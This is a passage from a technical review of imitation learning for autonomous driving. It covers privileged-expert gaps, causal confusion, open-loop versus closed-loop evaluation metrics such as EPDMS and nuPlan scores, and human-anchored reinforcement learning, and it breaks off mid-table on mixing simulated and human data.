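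To roughly estimate how much of the loss comes from copying, suppose slowing down carries a penalty of 1 and a collision a penalty of 1,000. The expert slows only when it has to, and its average penalty is 0.01 per van. Slowing at every van gives an average of 1, and always keeping speed gives 10. The learner's poorer view accounts for the increase from 0.01 to 1, which no training can remove, and copying accounts for the increase from 1 to 10.

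More demonstrations don't help, because they contain the same 99-to-1 mixture. DAgger doesn't help either, because the expert's label beside an empty van is still to keep going. Grislain and colleagues cite earlier work showing that a learner in this position always needs information about the desired behaviour besides the demonstrations.

Memory can help if the missing fact was visible earlier, for example if the camera recorded the pedestrian walking behind the van, but not if the pedestrian was behind the van all along. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) proves that if the learner's past observations determine everything the expert knew, the bound on the extra cost is of order T²ε, as in ordinary behaviour cloning.

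### Restricting what the expert uses

Engineers accept this risk because privileged experts make training much easier. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) attributes much of the method's influence to Learning by Cheating, a system that first trained a teacher on the simulator's exact state and then trained a student to copy it from images. The teacher learns to drive without having to recognise anything, and the student has a competent driver to copy. For years, better experts also produced better students. Nguyen and colleagues report that students have since levelled off well below their experts, so they made their expert easier to copy instead of making it drive better.

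The expert has three advantages over the learner. It reacts to things outside the learner's view (visibility asymmetry), and it knows positions and speeds more precisely than any sensor could measure them (uncertainty asymmetry). It also knows the whole route, while the learner has only a rough indication of where to go (intent asymmetry).

A modified version of PDM-Lite reduces the visibility asymmetry by ignoring road users outside the learner's camera view, with allowances for their size, the weather and the time of day. It also ignores traffic lights outside the camera's view. Speed limit signs are visible only now and then, so the expert drives at the lower of the posted limit and the typical speed of nearby vehicles. The learner can then infer a suitable speed from the traffic.

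The uncertainty asymmetry matters most when the expert leaves little margin. For example, a turn across oncoming traffic might take 2.6 seconds while a car 40 metres away approaches at 50 km/h. The car will arrive in 2.9 seconds, so the expert can turn with 0.3 seconds to spare. A learner that copies this decision but overestimates the distance by 4 metres has no margin left. Nguyen and colleagues therefore enlarged the oncoming vehicles in the expert's collision check, so that the expert waits for longer gaps. They also made the expert brake for visible hazards nearby, even when it predicts no collision, and drive more slowly at night and in heavy rain.

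They then recorded 40 hours of driving by the new expert, LEAD, with the same coverage as the original data, and trained an unchanged learner, TFv5, on each dataset. With the new data, its average driving score rose from 22.5 to 34.1 on Longest6 v2, a set of 36 routes of about 2 km, and from 83.6 to 84.9 on Bench2Drive, which has 220 routes of about 150 metres. These are averages over three trained models, and the gain on Longest6 v2 is well outside the spread between them. Under these scoring rules, a completed route scores about 22 with three vehicle collisions and 36 with two.

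The new expert's driving score was no higher than the old one's. Both scored 73 on Longest6 v2, and on Bench2Drive the score fell from 97.0 to 96.8. The new expert completed less of the long routes, 93% instead of 100%, but drove more of the short ones without an infraction. The learner therefore improved because the demonstrations were easier to follow.

The dataset combined two changes, hiding unseen road users from the expert and making it drive more cautiously, so the experiment does not show which one mattered. Caution alone could help a learner, since a slower car has more time to correct its mistakes. Restricting the expert's view also does not make it drive correctly at the van. An expert that ignores hidden pedestrians passes every van at the same speed, which is consistent but no safer. It would need to slow down when its view is blocked, and the main changes that Nguyen and colleagues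 describe do not include such a rule.

*Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) offers indirect evidence that an expert's consistency matters. Its method chooses speeds without imitating the expert's. With demonstrations from Think2Drive, a privileged expert trained by reinforcement learning, the method raised two planners' driving scores on Bench2Drive by 28.5 and 32.7 points. It lowered the score of a planner trained on LEAD's driving by 2.4 points. The paper attributes the difference to Think2Drive's inconsistent speeds in similar-looking scenes. However, the planner trained on LEAD already scored 94.7, far above the other two, so it had little room to improve.

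### Telling the learner where to go

With the new demonstrations, Nguyen and colleagues still found failures on open roads in clear weather. The expert follows a detailed route, but TFv5 receives only one target point some way ahead. If the target lies in the next lane, it doesn't indicate whether to change lanes now, after the next car or after the junction. TFv5 often steered straight for the target, regardless of traffic. When the target was in an unusual place, such as behind the car in a roundabout, path planning failed completely.

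Part of the trouble was in TFv5's network, which first worked out a plan from the scene and then passed it through a small recurrent network, a GRU, that started from the target point. This let the target override what the earlier layers had taken from the scene. The target affected only the path, because a separate output set the speed without using it. Once the car left its route, it could therefore turn sharply towards the target at a speed meant for driving straight. Nguyen and colleagues removed the GRU and supplied the target together with the scene, so the network could weigh one against the other.

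Next, they replaced the single target point with the previous, current and next target points. They also switched to the next target earlier, because a point two metres ahead gives almost no information about the route.

| Stage | Longest6 v2 | Bench2Drive |
|---|---|---|
| TFv5, original expert | 22.5 | 83.6 |
| TFv5, LEAD expert | 34.1 | 84.9 |
| GRU removed, target supplied with the scene | 40.7 | 87.3 |
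| Three route points | 42.1 | 89.3 |
| More data, wider camera view and radar | 62 | 95.2 |
| LEAD expert itself | 73 | 96.8 |

The three points made a clear difference on Bench2Drive, but their gain on Longest6 v2 is small enough to be due to chance. Removing the GRU changed how the network used the target without adding any information, so the gain from removing it did not come purely from narrowing the imitation gap. After the changes, the car also strayed from its route more often. The old policy had steered back to the target after drifting, which partly protected it against compounding errors.

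### The distance that remains

Giving the learner better sensors narrows the gap between it and the expert. In tests with a smaller image network and cameras covering all directions, adding a laser scanner and radar raised the Longest6 v2 score from 43 to 54. The best version of the new model, TFv6, still scored 11 points below its expert on Longest6 v2. On Bench2Drive it scored within 2 points of the expert, but it completed only 87% of routes without an infraction, compared with the expert's 97%. The gap was much wider in a town left out of training.

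Nguyen and colleagues attribute most of the remaining difference to compounding errors and suggest closed-loop training. *OPTED* (Da Col, Igl and colleagues, 2026) combines such training with a privileged teacher. The teacher learns by reinforcement learning in a fast simulator that supplies exact positions and a map but no images. The camera-based student then drives in reconstructions of real streets. From each state the student reaches, the teacher takes over in the fast simulator, and the teacher's path becomes the student's new training target.

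This raised the overall score of LTFv6, a camera-only relative of TFv6, from 26.5% to 41.8%, but the share of scenes with an at-fault collision rose from 10% to 23%. For a second student, VaVAM, the score rose from 3.9% to 37.1% and the at-fault share fell from 19% to 14%. The teacher still acts on exact positions and speeds, so its safety margins may be too narrow for a student with cameras, though the results do not separate this from other causes of collisions.

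A learner can also train on rewards for its own driving instead of copying an expert. *CLEAR* (Shi, Cai and colleagues, 2026) did this after an initial stage of imitation and raised a camera-based policy's score on Longest6 v2 from 18.4 to 39.9. The reward penalises a collision whether or not the learner could have foreseen it, so training can favour slowing down where the view is poor. Training also teaches recovery from drift, and the score does not show how much each contributed. An earlier model, SimLingo, scores 22 in Nguyen and colleagues' tests and 13 in Shi and colleagues', so scores from the two papers are not directly comparable and do not show that this method is worse than TFv6.

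### Copying people with a restricted view

Human drivers can also know more than the learner, because they notice things that the car's sensors miss. Grislain and colleagues give the example of a driver who reacts to a horn when the car has no microphone. A driver might also see a pedestrian's feet under a van. In the log, the car then slows down for no visible reason. The car also has advantages over the driver, such as sensors that cover the driver's blind spots, but human demonstrations won't show it how to use them.

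Engineers can restrict PDM-Lite's information and record it again, but they cannot restrict what a driver knew on a past drive. Grislain and colleagues therefore restricted the learner's information, to widen the gap between expert and learner and study it. They started with a maze of 13 by 13 squares. The expert always had the goal's location and went straight there, while the learner had only a view of the squares around its own position. The learner needed to search for the goal, but no demonstration showed searching, and behaviour cloning never learned it. When the expert and learner had the same view, whether full or restricted, cloning soon reached the best possible result.

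They then trained policies on 152,808 recorded scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset and tested them on another 44,097. Each policy had memory and received one of several inputs: the full scene, only what lay within 6 or 4 metres, only a 120-degree cone reaching 4 metres, a noisy estimate of its own position, or a scene with 70% of vehicle positions missing at each step. With the stopping distances used above, a car that sees only 4 metres ahead should not exceed about 17 km/h, but the human drivers had no reason to drive so slowly.

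Training minimised either the imitation loss alone or a sum of two losses:

L = L_imitation + 0.05 · L_RL.

The second term is a reinforcement-learning loss, with a penalty of 1 for every step in which the car overlaps another vehicle and 1 for every step off the road. A parked car would usually avoid both penalties, so training also needs the imitation term to teach the car to move.

| What the policy receives | Drives with a collision, imitation alone | With penalties | Drives leaving the road, imitation alone | With penalties |
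|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full scene | 22.2% | 21.2% | 7.8% | 6.7% |
| Within 6 metres | 23.5% | 22.7% | 5.7% | 4.5% |
| Within 4 metres | 24.3% | 24.3% | 7.2% | 4.3% |
| Cone of 4 metres | 25.2% | 24.7% | 8.3% | 7.0% |
| Noisy own position | 22.3% | 20.9% | 8.7% | 7.3% |
| 70% of vehicles missing | 23.0% | 21.7% | 8.0% | 6.9% |

Restricting the view had a surprisingly small effect on imitation. Collisions rose by at most 3 points, and policies limited to 4 or 6 metres in every direction left the road slightly less often than the policy given the full scene. The high collision rate at full view shows that the policies were already weak, which makes the effect of a poorer view harder to detect. The other vehicles followed their recordings, so they could not avoid the car.

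The penalties also helped the policy with the full view. Grislain and colleagues argue that even this policy has an imitation gap, since it lacks traffic sounds and other human cues. But the penalties apply while the policy is driving, so they also teach it to recover from its own errors, which could help any policy. The clearest sign of an imitation gap comes from the cone. There, the penalties cut the share of time spent overlapping another vehicle from 5.7% to 3.7%, but the policy moved further from the recorded human paths, as expected with a very short view. In most of the other versions, the policy became both safer and more like the human drivers. In the scenes that Grislain and colleagues inspected, policies trained with penalties braked hard when something entered their view, whereas a human driver had slowed smoothly in advance.

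### Inputs that give the answer away

Imitation can also fail because the learner has an input that predicts the expert's action without causing it, a problem researchers call causal confusion. Some also describe the imitation gap as a causal problem, but the two need different remedies. If the expert can observe a pedestrian that the learner can't, the learner needs more information or a more cautious policy. With causal confusion, extra information can cause the failure.

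Speed is the classic example. A car that waits 30 seconds at a red light, recorded ten times a second, produces 300 frames at zero speed. In 299 of them, the expert's next action is to stay stopped. A policy that follows the rule "if stopped, stay stopped" is right in 99.7% of these frames without using the traffic light. It is wrong in the one frame when the light turns green, so when it drives by itself, it never sets off.

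In *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019) called this the inertia problem and measured it in CARLA. They trained policies on 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours of driving by an expert program and counted test drives that failed because the car stood still without trying to accelerate. The share of such failures rose with the amount of training data. Most of the best results came from policies trained on only 10 hours, because the extra driving added many ordinary frames but little variety.

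Without the car's speed as an input, the driving policy could not tell from a single image whether to accelerate or brake to reach the right speed. Codevilla and colleagues therefore kept the input and trained the image network to predict the speed as well. This required the network to find visual signs of how fast a car should be going, such as a green light or free space ahead, which the policy could then use. In a new town with new weather, success rose from 66 to 90% on empty streets, from 54 to 56% in regular traffic and from 13 to 24% in dense traffic. The estimated variation between training runs was 4% on empty streets but 38% in dense traffic, so only the gain on empty streets is reliable. Even with speed prediction, some cars still failed to set off.

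DAgger can correct this kind of failure, although it cannot help at the van. When the policy sits at a green light, the expert labels each frame "go". The new data then contain many frames in which the car is stopped but should be moving, so zero speed no longer predicts staying still.

Without an expert to supply labels, engineers can hide the misleading input during part of training, as Bansal and colleagues did with past positions in ChauffeurNet. *Physics-Grounded Causal Auditing of End-to-End Driving Planners* (2026) describes similar measures in two later planners, PLUTO and PlanTF, such as masking the car's own motion and removing the vehicle ahead from the scene. If that vehicle were never removed, a planner could learn to brake whenever it brakes and ignore the traffic light. *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (2025) splits the network instead. One branch plans from the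 surroundings without the car's own motion, another plans mainly from that motion, and the system combines the two.

Zhu and colleagues found a newer version of the problem when they further trained a released planner on part of a 51-minute recording of human driving. The planner's inputs included the car's current acceleration. Once a driver has begun to brake, the planner can read the decision it is supposed to learn from this number. At 10 metres per second with braking of 3 metres per second squared, a car travels 14 metres in the next two seconds instead of 20, which a planner can predict from speed and acceleration without using the camera. But when the planner itself drives towards a stopped queue, no human has started to brake, so the acceleration is zero and the signal it relies on is missing.

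To confirm the cause, Zhu and colleagues kept the camera frames fixed and changed only the acceleration. They then corrected the training data in two ways. They computed the car's motion from past positions only, because some common estimates also use the next position. One such estimate is

a = (xₜ₊₁ − 2xₜ + xₜ₋₁) / Δt²,

where xₜ₊₁ is already part of the path that the planner has to predict. Past positions can still show that braking has begun, though. So they also set the acceleration to zero in half of the training samples and added random noise to it in the rest. An exact zero then tells the planner almost nothing about the driver, and only the scene can explain why the car slows down.

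Zhu and colleagues used this correction in the planner's further training before adding reinforcement learning, but their main comparisons do not isolate its effect on driving. The planner also still receives the car's speed, which can likewise reveal part of the answer, because a car already moving slowly towards a junction is often about to stop.

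## Measuring what the gap costs

A planner that infers the driver's braking from its acceleration input does well on recorded frames but drives badly. Engineers who test it only on recorded frames may not find the fault until it drives.

### Distance from the human path

The simplest test gives the policy a recorded scene and measures the average distance between its planned positions pₜ and the human driver's positions hₜ at the same moments:

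(1/T) Σₜ ‖pₜ − hₜ‖.

Measuring the distance between the policy's position and the recorded driver's works on any log and needs no simulator, but it counts every metre the same. Suppose one policy pulls away from a traffic light half a second later than the driver and otherwise drives identically. At 36 km/h it is 5 metres behind, so its error is 5 metres, although the delay harms nobody. A second policy keeps pace with the driver but passes a cyclist half a metre closer, so its error is 0.5 metres even if it hits the cyclist's handlebars.

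A policy that learned from PDM-Lite therefore loses points wherever its style differs from that of the person who was driving, and the test cannot separate these from points lost for bad driving. The path that minimises the squared distance can even be one that nobody drove, as in the cyclist example.

A planner can also become safer while deviating more from the human path. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026) describes further training of a planner called SparseDrive on artificial dangerous scenes. In closed-loop tests, the planner's collision rate fell from 28.0% to 12.2%, while its average distance from the human path rose from 0.609 to 0.668 metres, so distance alone would have favoured the old version.

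### NAVSIM's rule-based score

NAVSIM scores what would happen if the car followed its plan, whatever the human driver did. Its second version uses the Extended Predictive Driver Model Score, or EPDMS:

EPDMS = NC · DAC · DDC · TLC · (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·LK + 2·HC + 2·EC) / 16.

Every term lies between 0 and 1, and researchers usually report the result out of 100. *SV-WAM* (2026) gives the weights, and *DriveVLA-M0* (2026) defines the terms that the first version lacked.

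| Term | What it checks | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| NC | No collision for which the car is at fault | Multiplies |
| DAC | Staying on the drivable area | Multiplies |
| DDC | Driving in the right direction for the lane | Multiplies by 0, 0.5 or 1 |
| TLC | Obeying traffic lights | Multiplies by 0 or 1 |
| EP | Progress, relative to a rule-based planner | Weight 5 |
| TTC | Enough time before a possible collision | Weight 5 |
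| LK | Not staying far from the lane centre for long | Weight 2 |
| HC | Comfort, given the car's recent motion | Weight 2 |
| EC | Similar accelerations in consecutive plans | Weight 2 |

A car that waits behind a cyclist, makes 60% of the reference progress and passes every other check scores 14/16, or 0.875. A car that overtakes the cyclist safely with full progress scores 1, and a car that hits the cyclist scores 0.

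EPDMS still depends partly on the recorded driver. *Plug-and-Play Traffic Element Awareness for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a filter that compares the planner with the human on each term and cancels the penalty if the human committed the same violation. This is sensible when a delivery van blocks the lane and everyone has to cross the centre line. But it also lets a planner run a red light without penalty if the recorded driver ran it. When the logs come from many drivers, the standard therefore varies with the driver.

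The earlier score, PDMS, had only the first two multipliers, and its weighted average covered progress, time to collision and a single comfort term. In *When the Score Becomes the Target*, Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026) tested what PDMS missed by building 42 pairs of paths. The paths in each pair matched in everything PDMS scored, but one ran against the direction of its lane, for 8.8 metres on average, and the scores differed by 0.00002.

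EPDMS fixes that problem, but its comfort terms are still pass-or-fail, so a planner can drive much less smoothly without failing them. In the same study, comfort failed in only 0.14% of NAVSIM evaluations. A released version of ReCogDrive, a planner trained with PDMS as its reward, raised its score from 0.863 to 0.905, but the abrupt heading changes in its plans more than tripled and its lane-keeping score fell from 0.860 to 0.802. The simulated controller smooths the plan before scoring, which hides much of this roughness. When the team smoothed another planner's paths themselves, they removed at least 70% of the heading changes and moved its score by less than 0.01.

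Training on a score can improve unscored measures too. NoRD, another planner in the comparison, improved its PDMS by 0.108 and most of the unscored measures. But a planner trained on a score still needs a second test with other criteria.

### Human ratings and pseudo-simulation

Waymo's dataset of rare scenes, WOD-E2E, is used to score planned paths by comparing them with paths that people have rated. A planned five-second path earns full credit if it stays within a set region around a rated path, and the credit falls exponentially outside that region. If raters approved of both waiting and passing, a planner can do either without losing credit, but a path halfway between them may earn little. A good path that no rater considered also loses credit.

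The rating score differs only slightly between poor and good planners. Nguyen and colleagues report 7.31 for a small network that receives no camera images and 8.10 for the human drivers. On the first version of NAVSIM, the corresponding scores were 65.6 and 94.5 out of 100. A planner without camera images can thus earn much of the human drivers' score from its own current motion, because most cars continue roughly as they were going.

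Both tests stop after one plan. Pseudo-simulation adds a second, without running a full simulator. Before the test, engineers use a neural reconstruction of each street to render images from positions around the recorded path. The policy first plans from the real image. It then plans again from the prepared images, and the second-stage scores count for more where the prepared position is close to the end of the first plan. *Imagine Smarter, Drive Faster* (2026) gives the combined score as

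EPDMS_first · Σⱼ wⱼ · EPDMS_second,ⱼ,

where the weights wⱼ add up to 1. Suppose the first plan scores 0.9, and three follow-up scenes with weights 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 score 0.8, 0.5 and 0. The result is 0.9 × 0.63, or about 0.57. A planner that matches the log but cannot recover from a small displacement loses most of its points in the second factor. The network without cameras scored 12.7 here, and even a planner with exact knowledge of the scene reached only 51.3.

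The test contains only one round of feedback, though, and only from positions that engineers prepared, so it can still miss an error that becomes serious after seven or eight plans. Scores called EPDMS also differ in what they include. *SimScale* (2025) notes that the version for navhard, NAVSIM's set of hard scenes, adds the second stage and traffic that reacts to the car.

### What closed-loop driving adds

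Closed-loop driving can measure compounding error in full, while the other tests at best sample it. *Driving on Memory* (2026) compares a camera-based planner with two planners without cameras. In open loop, the results resembled those on NAVSIM. In closed loop, the camera-based planner's lead grew substantially, although the drives were equally short. After the first plan, the planners no longer received the human driver's true speed and acceleration, so they could not continue a motion the human had begun.

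But closed-loop results depend on the traffic, and when the traffic is replayed, a difference in driving style can cause a crash. *Lao Siji* (2026), a study that adapts openpilot to reconstructed streets, describes a car that stops on time but sets off slightly later than the recorded driver. The replayed vehicle behind does not react and drives into it. The half-second delay that made a 5-metre difference in the distance test may make the car fail the whole scene here.

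The controller that turns plans into motion also affects closed-loop results. *When the Score Becomes the Target* compares tests in which the car exactly follows its planned path with tests in which a simulated controller tracks it. Some of the gains from training on a score in one kind of test became losses in the other.

### The nuPlan results of 2023

The disagreement between open-loop and closed-loop results became widely visible on nuPlan. In *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023) tested planners on 1,118 scenarios of 15 seconds, giving them the exact positions of other road users as input. All scores are out of 100.

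| Planner | Open-loop score | Closed loop, traffic replayed | Closed loop, vehicles react |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Open (small learned network) | 86 | 50 | 54 |
| IDM (rule-based car following) | 38 | 76 | 77 |
| PDM-Closed (rule-based, compares 15 options) | 42 | 93 | 92 |
| PDM-Hybrid (PDM-Closed with learned later positions) | 84 | 93 | 92 |
| Human log, replayed | 100 | 94 | 80 |

PDM-Open had the best open-loop score of any planner without any information about other road users. Its only inputs were the route's centre line and the car's own motion. In one scenario, IDM chose a different lane from the human driver and stayed safely in it, which gave it a low open-loop score but a high closed-loop one. PDM-Open predicted the human's lane, then extrapolated its own small errors until the car left the road.

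PDM-Hybrid shows that the open-loop score can have little to do with how well a planner drives. It starts from PDM-Closed's path and lets a network correct only the positions more than two seconds ahead. nuPlan's controller uses only the first two seconds of each plan, so the corrections barely affect where the car goes. The corrections doubled the open-loop score from 42 to 84 and left both closed-loop scores unchanged.

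PDM-Closed picks its path with a formula that closely resembles nuPlan's own score, which helps it on this test, so the result does not prove that rules beat learning. DriveMLP, which learned by driving in closed loop, has since come within 5 points of it on the same set of scenarios. The measure can also underrate competent drivers. The human log scores 80 in reacting traffic, below a rule-based planner, because the replayed human cannot adjust to vehicles that now move differently.

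### A planner that scored better and crashed more

The planner part of Released-to-Real, which also corrected detectors for new cameras, shows the same conflict while engineers adapt a planner to human driving. Zhu and colleagues adapted SimWAM, a released planner that uses one front camera, with a single 13 km human drive through a city centre. They kept some street blocks for testing. Their open-loop score was EPDMS with three more multipliers, for stop signs, pedestrians on crossings and people directing traffic.

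In the closed-loop test, a world model generated the camera images while the planner drove through 90 four-second events. The car succeeded if it caused no collision, stayed on the road, obeyed the rules and did not stop without a reason.

| Training | Open-loop score | Success | At-fault collisions | Rule violations | Stalls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released planner | 0.698 | 82.2% | 4.4% | 0.0% | 10.0% |
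| Imitation of the human drive | 0.784 | 84.4% | 7.8% | 5.6% | 0.0% |
| Imitation, then training on the whole-path score | 0.809 | 78.1% | 12.2% | 8.9% | 0.0% |
| Imitation, then training in the world model | 0.779 | 93.0% | 1.5% | 0.0% | 3.7% |
| Imitation, then the human-anchored method | 0.785 | 95.2% | 1.9% | 0.0% | 1.5% |

Training on human driving removed the stalls but added collisions. Training on the whole-path score then produced the best open-loop result and the worst driving. Most of the open-loop gain in that stage came from the comfort term, while progress fell slightly.

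Zhu and colleagues traced the problem to the start of each path. The planner proposes four seconds of driving, but the car follows only the first 0.53 seconds before the planner proposes a new path. They kept the camera frames fixed, varied the planner's input speed, and measured how far the speed of the first planned segment exceeded it. The released planner's first segment was 0.18 metres per second too fast, compared with 0.64 for the planner after imitation and 0.70 for the one trained on the whole-path score.

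The speed offset hardly matters in a single plan. On 300 frames, the team made the first segment of the human driver's own path 1 metre per second faster and left later speeds unchanged, and the score moved by less than 0.001 on average. In closed loop, each new plan starts from the speed the last one produced and adds the offset again. Four seconds contain about seven full segments, so an offset of 0.70 metres per second can leave the car 4.9 metres per second (almost 18 km/h) too fast and about 10 metres too far along. With the released planner's offset, the same calculation gives a speed error of 1.3 metres per second and a position error of less than 3 metres. The calculation assumes that nothing in the scene makes the planner slow down, so the usual effect is smaller.

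This is a better explanation for why training on the whole-path score didn't help than for why the driving got worse. The offset was already 0.64 after imitation, when the collision rate was 7.8%. The offset then rose by only 0.06 while the collision rate rose to 12.2%, so other changes in the planner probably contributed to the worse driving.

### How the human-anchored method works

Zhu and colleagues' remedy, Human-Anchored Reinforcement Learning or HA-RL, lets the planner experience the results of its own speed without generating new video. If oₖ is the recorded image at step k and s̃ₖ the car's simulated position and motion, the planner produces a path τₖ from both, and the car executes the first Δ seconds of it:

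τₖ = π(oₖ, s̃ₖ), s̃ₖ₊₁ = V(s̃ₖ, first Δ seconds of τₖ).

The images still come from the human drive, but the speed is now the planner's own. The two are inconsistent, since a faster car would have come closer to the queue ahead, but the difference is small over a few seconds. The reward, R_exec, then scores the motion the car executed over several plans instead of a single complete path.

The human anchor is a second factor. For comparable conditions, the team took the range [l, h] of speed changes that the human driver made in the first segment, widened it by 1 metre per second on each side, and gave a safe plan with speed change Δv the value

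R_hum = max(0, 1 − distance from Δv to the widened range, in metres per second).

The total reward is R_exec · (0.5 + 0.5 · R_hum), and an unsafe plan gets 0. If the human's speed changed by between −1.0 and +0.5 metres per second, the widened range runs from −2.0 to +1.5. A safe plan that speeds up by 1.8 is 0.3 outside that range, so R_hum is 0.7 and the plan keeps 85% of its reward. Slower and faster drivers within the range get the same R_hum, so the anchor, unlike the distance test, does not penalise moderate differences in style.

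After this training, the offset was −0.07 metres per second. The executed-motion reward alone brought success to 94.4%. Adding the human anchor raised success by less than one event in 90, although it also restored the open-loop score from 0.763 to 0.785. The anchor therefore contributed less than the name suggests. Updating both the speed and the images in the world model gave 93.0% success, so generating new images brought no visible benefit, and each simulated drive took 17 seconds instead of 0.9.

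### How far the result reaches

Ninety events is a small sample, and the fall in success from 82.2% to 78.1% amounts to fewer than four of them. The other changes are larger, with collisions rising from 4 to 11 and a human-anchored gain of about 12 events. The figures for the reinforcement-learning stages are averages over three training runs, so one unlucky run is less likely to have caused the fall, but all the runs faced the same events.

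The team chose 45 of the events because the released planner failed in them in open loop, and the other 45 from the same types of scene where it did not fail. This selection puts the released planner at a disadvantage, since almost any change to a planner will fix some of its known failures. The rise to 95.2% may therefore be smaller on ordinary streets. The fall to 78.1% is more striking because it happened despite this bias. Comparisons among the three methods that started from the imitation-trained planner are fairer.

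The world model passed two sensible checks. Replaying the recorded human path in it completed all 90 events, and plans made from generated and real images of the same moments ended a median of 0.15 metres apart. Both checks only cover positions on or near the human's path, so they don't show how good the images are after a policy has gone wrong. Other road users moved as they had in the recordings.

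Zhu and colleagues also repeated the training on NAVSIM, with 180 events, and the reversal did not recur. Success rose from 53.9% to 88.3% after imitation, to 89.6% after training on the whole-path score and to 90.9% with HA-RL. So a whole-path score can mislead engineers, but it does not always. On the original 90 events, the score was close to useless for choosing between planners. Where the released planner and a planner trained on a whole-path score had different outcomes, the successful one had the higher score in 43% of events in one comparison and 49% in another. Scoring the executed motion with HA-RL's rollout raised these figures to 73% and 69%.

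### Evidence from other teams

*When the Score Becomes the Target* shares authors with Released-to-Real, so it is not an independent check, but other teams have found the same kind of reversal. In *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a planner called AutoVLA got safely past the point of conflict in 59.5% of difficult scenarios. After open-loop post-training, that rate fell to 22.7%, while the planner's progress in matched easier scenarios rose from 0.948 to 0.978. The open-loop stage had apparently made the planner keep moving where it should have yielded. Two rounds of closed-loop training raised the rate of safe passage to 78.5% and lowered progress in the easier scenarios to 0.915.

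*Lao Siji* reports a milder case. Among related versions of the policy, the one with longer imitation training had the smallest distance from human paths but added the most at-fault failures in closed loop. The change in the overall score was too small to distinguish from chance.

NavSafe-∞, a 2026 benchmark by Bao and colleagues, tests the question more broadly. *Early Readability of Trajectory Quality in Diffusion Driving Planners* (2026) describes the benchmark's 280 safety-related scenarios, which span 28 categories, are built from real driving logs and run in closed loop with photorealistic images. According to *AutoAgent0* (2026), each scenario replays the log for two seconds before the policy takes over, and the driving score multiplies task completion by penalties for infractions. Zhu and colleagues summarise the benchmark's findings in terms close to their own, reporting that open-loop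 gains do not reliably carry over to closed-loop safety and that reinforcement learning on open-loop scores can trade safety margin for progress.

The imitation-trained version of ReCogDrive scores about 0.86 on NAVSIM but succeeds in 29.4% of NavSafe-∞ scenarios. NavSafe-∞ focuses on dangerous events by design, so the drop can't be attributed to closed-loop driving alone.

*BridgeSim* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which shares some authors with NavSafe-∞, attributes the gap between open and closed loop to two causes. The policy receives unfamiliar observations, and it was trained for an objective that differs from driving well in closed loop. The speed offset comes mainly from the second cause, since HA-RL removed it while the planner still received recorded images.

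### Separating the expert from the environment

None of these measures shows how much of a policy's loss comes from the change of demonstrator and how much from the change of environment. An experiment could separate the two effects by varying demonstrator and environment independently, using the same network and the same amount of data for all four combinations.

| Demonstrator | Simulated streets | Real streets |
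|---|---|---|
| One program | PDM-Lite drives in CARLA | A rule-based planner chooses the path in recorded scenes |
| Many people | People drive in CARLA with a wheel and pedals | Ordinary human logs |

All four policies would then take the same closed-loop test in reconstructions of real streets. Suppose, with invented scores, that the policies trained on the program's driving score 40 with simulated streets and 70 with real ones, while those trained on people's driving score 48 and 82. Moving from the program to people gains 8 points with simulated training and 12 with real training, or 10 on average. Moving from simulated to real streets gains 30 points with the program and 34 with people, or 32 on average. Human demonstrations help more when the images are also real, and the difference between 8 and 12 measures this interaction. An experiment with only the first and last policies would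 find the total gap of 42 points but couldn't determine how much each change contributed.

The test's design must not favour one demonstrator. Measuring distance from human logs would favour policies that learned from people, and a score built like PDM-Closed's formula could favour policies that learned from the program. The program must also work with roughly the information that the learner has, as in LEAD, or the comparison will mix the effects of driving style and privileged knowledge. To find how much compounding error contributes, engineers would compare each policy's plans on the expert's states with its plans on the states it reaches itself. Each case needs several training runs, because TFv5's scores on Longest6 v2 varied by more than 4 points between runs on the same data.

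Interactions of this kind can be large. Zhu and colleagues ran two planners with different detectors in 16-second closed-loop tests. PDM-Closed succeeded in 89.7% of events with exact object positions and 71.4% with a poorly adapted detector, a loss of 18 points. The success rate of Diffusion Planner, a learned planner, fell from 56.8% to 48.0%, a loss of 9 points. The same perception errors thus reduced the two planners' success rates by different amounts, so a single figure for "the perception gap" would have been misleading.

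Experiments also need a control for unfamiliar streets. Nguyen and colleagues tested TFv6 on CARLA's Town13, whose 20 routes average 12.4 km, using a driving score adjusted for distance. The policy scored 14.65 when its training data included Town13 and 4.04 when it didn't, with the same expert program and simulator. Average route completion fell from 72% to 40%. Unfamiliar streets alone therefore reduced an already low score by almost three quarters. Researchers who train a policy in CARLA's towns and test it in Boston would count this loss as part of the gap between simulator and reality, unless they also measured the drop in an unseen simulated town.

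None of the three studies reports all four cases of the two-by-two design. Nguyen and colleagues change the program but stay in the simulator, Zhao and colleagues separate observations from objectives, and Zhu and colleagues adapt a planner already trained on real driving. The case with many people driving in the simulator takes the most work, since it needs a large group of drivers and many hours at the wheel. The program's paths on real streets take much less work, because a rule-based planner such as PDM-Closed can produce them from the maps and object tracks already in nuPlan.

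## Combining simulated and human driving in training

Engineers who have both a simulator and human driving logs must decide what a policy should learn from each. They can use the simulator only to teach the policy to recognize what is in a scene, and use the human logs to teach it to drive. They can also train it on simulated and human actions together, or have it learn to drive entirely in simulation, with little or no human driving to copy. The more of its driving the policy learns in simulation, the more a program or a reward determines its driving style.

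### Perception from the simulator, driving from people

Nguyen and colleagues chose the most cautious option for LTFv6, their camera-only planner. They recorded CARLA drives with the same camera set-up as the real cars and similar lighting, and favoured scenes with dense traffic. From these drives they used only the labels for what is where. The loss for one frame then has the form

L = L_perception + m · L_driving,

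where m is 1 for a human frame and 0 for a simulated one. A simulated cyclist helps the network learn to locate cyclists, but only the human logs teach it how to pass one.

Training for NAVSIM began with 100,000 CARLA frames mixed into the human data. The CARLA frames were phased out over the first 30 passes, and the last 90 passes used only human data. For Waymo's rare scenes, training used CARLA first and human driving afterwards.

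| Test | Human data only | With CARLA labels | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAVSIM, first version | 85.4 | 86.4 | 94.5 (human drivers) |
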